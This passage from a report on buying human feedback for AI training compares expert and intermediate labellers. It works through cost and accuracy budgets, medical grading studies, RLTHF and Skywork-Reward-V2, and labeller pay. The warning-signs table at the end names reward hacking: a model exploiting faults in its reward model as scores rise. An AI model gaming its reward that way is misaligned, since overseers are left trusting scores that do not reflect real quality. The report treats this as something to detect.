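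These figures don't mean that most official answers are wrong. For four of the tests, the reviewers looked only at questions that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and those are more likely to be faulty. The reviewers also saw the model's solutions, so a persuasive but wrong solution could have misled them. Even so, they found defects in 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

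Once a model becomes more accurate than the experts, disagreement with them changes its meaning. Suppose a specialist is right with probability *s* and a model with probability *m*, their mistakes are independent, and each question has two possible answers. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

$$\frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s)+s(1-m)}$$

If a specialist is right 95% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the model is right in only 32% of their disagreements. If the model is right 98% of the time, it is right in 72% of them, so most of the answers the specialist marks as model errors are the specialist's own mistakes.

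A perfect model would score only 95% against this specialist's answers, while a model that copied all the specialist's mistakes would score 100%. Training a model on the same answers would reward it for copying those mistakes. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for flawed tests can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

A project can still use expert labels if it treats them as evidence that may need correcting. When a specialist and a strong model disagree, a second specialist should work out the answer before seeing either solution, then compare the two without knowing which came from the AI. The project should also recheck some cases where the specialist and the model agree, since both may have made the same mistake. A calculation or test can often settle a disagreement in physics or programming, but in ethics and much of alignment research, a disagreement could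 mean either that the model is wrong or that the expert missed something.

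## Dividing the work between the two groups

Most projects can use both groups. The student could label every pair and pass the disputed ones to the physician, or the physician could label and leave the student to write out the reasons. A model could also label the pairs first, with the physician checking only the labels that look doubtful. Each arrangement saves specialists' time by excluding some of the work from their review in advance, and mistakes in that work can build up unnoticed.

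### Experts settle the splits

In the simplest arrangement, two intermediates label each pair and an expert sees it only if they disagree. Suppose each intermediate is right with probability *p* and the expert with probability *s*, and their labels cost *c*ᵢ and *c*ₑ. For each pair, on average,

$$\text{cost} = 2c_i + 2p(1-p)\,c_e, \qquad \text{accuracy} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,s$$

where 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the share of pairs on which the two intermediates disagree.

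Take 10,000 comparisons, with an expert who charges $10 a label and is right 85% of the time, and intermediates who charge $2.50. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

| Arrangement | If intermediates are 70% right | If intermediates are 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| One expert for each pair | $100,000, 85.0% right | $100,000, 85.0% right |
| Two intermediates, expert on splits | $92,000, 84.7% right | $82,000, 91.2% right |
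| Three intermediates, majority vote | $75,000, 78.4% right | $75,000, 89.6% right |

If each intermediate is right 70% of the time, they disagree on 4,200 pairs, and the project pays them $50,000 and the expert $42,000. This saves $8,000 compared with using only the expert and loses almost no accuracy. If each is right 80% of the time, the project saves $18,000 and accuracy rises six points, because when two intermediates agree, they are right 94% of the time, more often than the expert. A pilot test to measure the intermediates' accuracy could easily pay for itself.

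The figures are based on the assumptions that everyone makes mistakes independently and that the expert is as accurate on split pairs as on the others. The second assumption is optimistic, since a pair that divides students may also be hard for a physician. If the expert is right on only 75% of the split pairs, overall accuracy falls to 80.5% in the first case and 88.0% in the second.

### Why experts should check agreed pairs

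Nobody reviews the pairs on which the intermediates agree. At 70% accuracy, they agree on the wrong answer for 900 pairs, while the expert gets 630 of the disputed pairs wrong, so most of the remaining errors are in pairs that nobody reviews.

Shared mistakes make this worse. Suppose the students have the misconception from the earlier example, which affects 15% of pairs, and each student judges only 20% of those pairs correctly. The students then agree more often, so the number of splits falls from 4,200 to about 3,300. The total cost drops to about $83,200, but accuracy also drops, to 81.6%. A manager who looks only at the budget and the number of splits will think the project is improving.

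An expert could check for this by labelling a random 400 of the agreed pairs without seeing the students' labels, at a cost of $4,000. The expert would contradict the students on about 116 of them. But because the expert also makes mistakes, they would contradict students with no misconception on about 103, so the total is very weak evidence of a misconception. Comparing topics would give much clearer evidence, because the expert would reject the students' answer on about 80% of the roughly 61 pairs that involve the misconception, compared with 20% of the rest.

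The manager could then send the other 960 or so agreed pairs on that topic to the expert. This would raise accuracy to 89.7% and cost another $9,600, for a total of about $96,800. It works only if experts don't share the misconception and someone can recognise which pairs it affects.

On other topics, the expert shouldn't automatically overrule the students. Two students who agree on an ordinary pair are right 93% of the time, so they are still right in about 71% of cases when one expert contradicts them. A second expert should review the pair before the first overrules the students.

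The project might also do better without double labelling. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, provided the workers are good enough. The $92,000 in the table would buy 36,800 single labels from intermediates. A reward model might learn more from those than from 10,000 more accurate labels, although it would also learn any mistakes the labellers share. The expert would still need to check a random sample.

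### Voting and discussion

*Adjudication* means settling a disagreement between labellers by a further judgement or a discussion. In the budget above, one expert does it alone. The best comparison of voting with discussion comes from medicine. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes.

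Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had caught 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus rated as moderate or worse, while a majority vote of the three caught 88%. The false alarm rate was below 1% for each specialist and for the majority vote.

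The vote missed 25 of the 210 cases. In 22 of those, two specialists had recorded no disease at all, so the vote discarded something that the third had presumably noticed and later persuaded the others to accept. Adding three general ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs didn't help, as a majority vote of all six doctors missed 32 cases. The comparison favours the specialists because they also set the standard, but the general ophthalmologists were individually about as good as two of the three specialists.

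Krause and colleagues can't tell us how many cases all three specialists missed, because the specialists never discussed photographs on which they agreed, and the consensus counts their shared judgment as correct. The budget also leaves shared errors undetected, but among less qualified people.

The discussions also improved the grading rules. The specialists found that the official definitions were unclear in some cases, such as whether a photograph with many small bleeds showed moderate or severe disease. Many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. They also learned to recognise dust spots and other camera faults that looked like disease. A feedback project can add such lessons to its instructions, where they will help with every later pair.

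Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, so a project has to limit how much it uses. Krause and colleagues developed an AI system using consensus grades, which come from discussion, for only 3,737 photographs, or 0.22% of the total. They used these grades to choose the system's settings and trained it on the other photographs, which had ordinary grades. They credit this use of consensus grades with a significant improvement, but they also added training data and changed the design, so it isn't clear how much the consensus grades contributed.

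The case for using consensus grades in testing is stronger. When the system received sharper images, its score for detecting any disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus grades. (The score is the chance that the system ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.) Against the majority grades, it rose by about 0.01. With only the noisier majority grades, the researchers might have dismissed a real improvement. A project that can arrange discussion of only a few hundred pairs should probably use them to test its models.

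Some projects discard the items their annotators disagree on most instead of resolving the disagreement. Yasunaga and colleagues asked three people to compare each pair of open-ended answers and excluded pairs on which all three gave different verdicts. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but doing the same with a training set could remove the most useful cases.

### Sending hard items to experts

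A project could save more by predicting which items are hard before anyone labels them. Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, tried this on summaries of medical trials. Crowdworkers had already marked the phrases describing the patients, treatments and outcomes in 4,741 summaries. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict which sentences crowdworkers would get wrong, then had people with advanced medical degrees label the hardest summaries and a similar number of random ones.

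A system trained on the combined labels did better when the experts had labelled the hard summaries instead of random ones. Yang and colleagues also found that removing the hardest 4% to 6% of sentences slightly improved the results, so a project that can't afford experts for its hardest items may lose little by dropping them.

Agreement among crowdworkers was a poor guide to how difficult a sentence was, since the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3. In many sentences, a model picked out a phrase that no crowdworker did. The model was wrong about some of these sentences, but others were difficult. This is another reason to check items on which crowdworkers agree.

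Yang and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Dumitrache and colleagues, which found no clear advantage in using experts for medical text, but its "experts" were medical students. The difference between the two findings could mean that students add little over crowdworkers while fully trained doctors add more. But the earlier tasks also seem to have been easier, so the findings don't settle whether training explains the difference.

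*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes a method that skips items on which a model is confident and gives the rest to the best-qualified workers. On several datasets, it needed only one label for every ten items to come close to the accuracy of having every worker label everything. However, that accuracy is a low standard if the workers share a mistake.

### What RLTHF compared

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report a result that sounds ideal for expensive experts, which is that a project can match full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. The method works as follows:

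1. An AI model, in this case GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, it then compares the score of the answer that GPT-4o chose with the score of the other one.
3. A large gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice suggests that the label fits the general pattern. If the gap is strongly negative, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs next in line.
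4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that looked safest. Then the cycle starts again.

Each round used human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the data, or 1% of the total. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, six rounds raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven rounds raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs improved accuracy far less.

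No experts took part in the study, so it doesn't show that experts need to label only 6% of a dataset. The human labels came from two public datasets that other companies had collected years earlier, mostly from ordinary paid labellers.

The labels had also been cleaned in a way that a new project couldn't copy cheaply. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% in one dataset and 20% in the other), and treated the result as the truth. So the 6% of human labels that the method used had already been corrected with the help of the other 94%. Many of the "right" answers also came from a reward model, which probably favours a method built around reward models.

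Cleaning the human labels made a big difference. On the conversations, a chatbot trained on the original labels beat a baseline 51.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the cleaned labels and 58.1% for one trained with RLTHF. Xu and colleagues had good reasons to clean the data, since both datasets contain many errors, but the comparison provides little evidence about buying labels from a physician.

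The method also has a more basic weakness. It looks for labels that don't fit the pattern, and a consistent mistake is part of the pattern. If GPT-4o favored answers that recommended a lumbar puncture after every first seizure, the reward model would learn to favor them with confidence, and physicians would probably never see those pairs. In RLTHF, people do check some confident labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the pairs. That should catch a model that gets the whole task wrong, but it could easily miss a mistake about one procedure.

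### Looking for confident errors

A better approach is to compare the model with trusted human labels and look for more pairs like the ones it gets wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this at the Chinese company Skywork AI. People carefully labelled a small "gold" set, and AI models labelled a much larger one. A reward model learned from the AI labels and took a test on the gold set. For each gold pair, the system then searched a pool of public pairs, whose existing labels nobody had verified, for similar ones. It fetched eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, and otherwise

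$$k = \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$$

where *p* is the probability the reward model gave to the right answer and the brackets mean rounding up. A probability of 0.6 leads to four similar pairs, and 0.9 leads to only one. AI models then gave these pairs fresh labels, using similar gold pairs as examples.

After eight rounds and about a million pairs, Liu and colleagues switched to an automatic process that needed no further human labels and left 26 million pairs for training. Their largest reward model, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven tests they used.

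This approach can catch a reward model's confident mistake about lumbar punctures only if the gold set includes a pair, correctly labelled by a physician, that the mistake causes the model to get wrong. So specialists should label a varied gold set, including some pairs chosen at random, as well as the pairs on which the model is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues let their human labellers use search engines and AI assistants, but required them to use a search engine for facts and banned them from relying entirely on AI for a verdict. This policy is more permissive than NVIDIA's ban on AI tools and probably more realistic for hard questions, but it could let an AI model's misconceptions into the labels that are supposed to reveal them. A project that allows AI help should have people label at least some gold pairs without it.

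### Experts label and intermediates explain

If a project needs reasons as well as labels, the physician can label the seizure answers in fifteen seconds, and the student can write out why answer A is better for the physician to correct. Like Doyle's apprentices, the student works from someone else's judgement and shows where it needs more explanation. The project gets an expert's label and a full rationale without paying the expert to write the rationale.

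The student might invent a reason for the physician's choice. A student who knows the physician chose A can always find something wrong with B, and the physician may approve any explanation that sounds medically reasonable. The label would then be correct and the reason sound, but the reason would have nothing to do with the choice. To prevent this, the physician could type a few words with the label, such as "no imaging", and the student would have to base the rationale on them.

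Students should also label each pair before they learn the physician's choice. If the student preferred the other response, the draft should say why, and the physician should answer that point. This would produce the explanations that other students most need, and sometimes reveal that the physician made a careless mistake.

Busy experts may approve drafts without reading them properly. The project can test this by adding a false claim to one draft in twenty, such as a complaint that A leaves out a lumbar puncture, and counting how many the experts remove. It should keep the planted claims out of the training data.

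No study appears to have compared this arrangement with having experts write their own rationales. A project could use each method on half its pairs, then ask other specialists, who don't know which method produced each rationale, to check for errors and omissions. The comparison should include the time experts spend on corrections, because fixing a bad draft can take longer than starting again.

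### Who AI companies hire

Companies have moved towards specialists. In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI laid off at least 500 of the generalist "AI tutors" who labelled data for its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* describes their work as broad tasks such as annotating videos, and reports that xAI planned to make its specialist team ten times larger. By June 2026, however, xAI had paused hiring specialists for Grok, according to Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026).

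Other buyers have looked for people with particular training. For their test of reward models, Yasunaga and colleagues had the data company Surge AI recruit annotators for mathematics and for each of 30 academic subjects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report from October, says that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the site that supplied many of the lay judges in the debate experiments.

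Advertised pay varies enormously:

| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 |
| Generalist on Mercor, a recruitment platform | $50 to $60 |
| Median for all AI training jobs on one job board | $50 |

The first three figures come from PYMNTS, and the last from AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collected 3,262 advertised rates in early December. Pay also varies within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance, and another offering $24. Advertised rates may not match what people earn, but a range that wide suggests "expert" covers very different people.

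"Generalist" can be misleading too. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is for current or recent master's students, or people with two or three years' experience and a degree from a prestigious institution. The work involves writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Many of these people would count as intermediates in this report if the questions were in their own field. Job boards also list plenty of work that needs no senior specialist, including transcription, writing, translation and recording data for robots.

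A $10 label pays for two minutes of an expert's time at $300 an hour, and a $2.50 label pays for three minutes of an intermediate's time at $50 an hour. But the student in the seizure example took ten minutes, which would cost $8.33 at the intermediate's rate, while the physician's fifteen seconds would cost only $1.25 at the expert's rate. Two such students would cost over thirteen times as much as the physician. For quick labels, an expert may therefore be cheaper despite the higher hourly rate, and students' time is better spent giving reasons.

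The savings also depend on how much less intermediates are paid than experts. If an expert label costs $10 and intermediates are right 70% of the time, sending the expert only the items on which two intermediates disagree saves money as long as an intermediate label costs less than $2.90. A software engineer at $120 an hour earns only about twice as much as a Mercor generalist. If they work at the same speed, two generalists cost nearly as much as the engineer, and the project still has to pay the engineer to settle the disagreements.

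Hiring shows what companies believe works, or what they think their customers want, but not what does work. They may also want specialists because AI models can now do much of the easy labelling, and someone has to write the hard questions and rubrics that remain.

### Warning signs during a project

A drop in disputes, flagged pairs or corrections saves money, so managers will naturally welcome it. But it can also mean that people or models have started making the same mistakes, or that nobody is checking carefully.

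| Warning sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediates disagree less, but experts reject as many agreed labels as before | Labellers are copying each other or learning the same bad habits | Hide their labels from each other and test them on new pairs with known answers |
| Experts reject agreed labels mostly on one topic | A shared misconception | Send that topic to experts and relabel the earlier pairs |
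| Experts usually side with the intermediate who wrote more | Experts are judging the explanations instead of the answers | Hide the intermediates' labels and reasons until the expert has chosen |
| Discussions nearly always end with the most senior person's view | Deference | Collect written verdicts first and let the senior person speak last |
| Experts approve almost every draft rationale unchanged | They aren't reading closely | Plant errors, and pay for fewer but more careful reviews |
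| A model flags fewer pairs, but a random sample contains as many errors as before | The model is confidently wrong | Add the errors to the gold set and search for similar pairs |
| Different people's reasons start to use the same phrases | Labellers are pasting text from a chatbot | Ask them to explain recent labels in a short call, and set aside doubtful work |
| Reward scores keep rising, but specialists don't prefer the new answers | The main model is exploiting faults in the reward model | Stop training, have specialists label the new answers and retrain the reward model |

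Most of these responses require spending money after the first labels arrive. In the worked budget, finding and correcting the students' misconception cost about $13,600, so a manager should keep at least that much in reserve.
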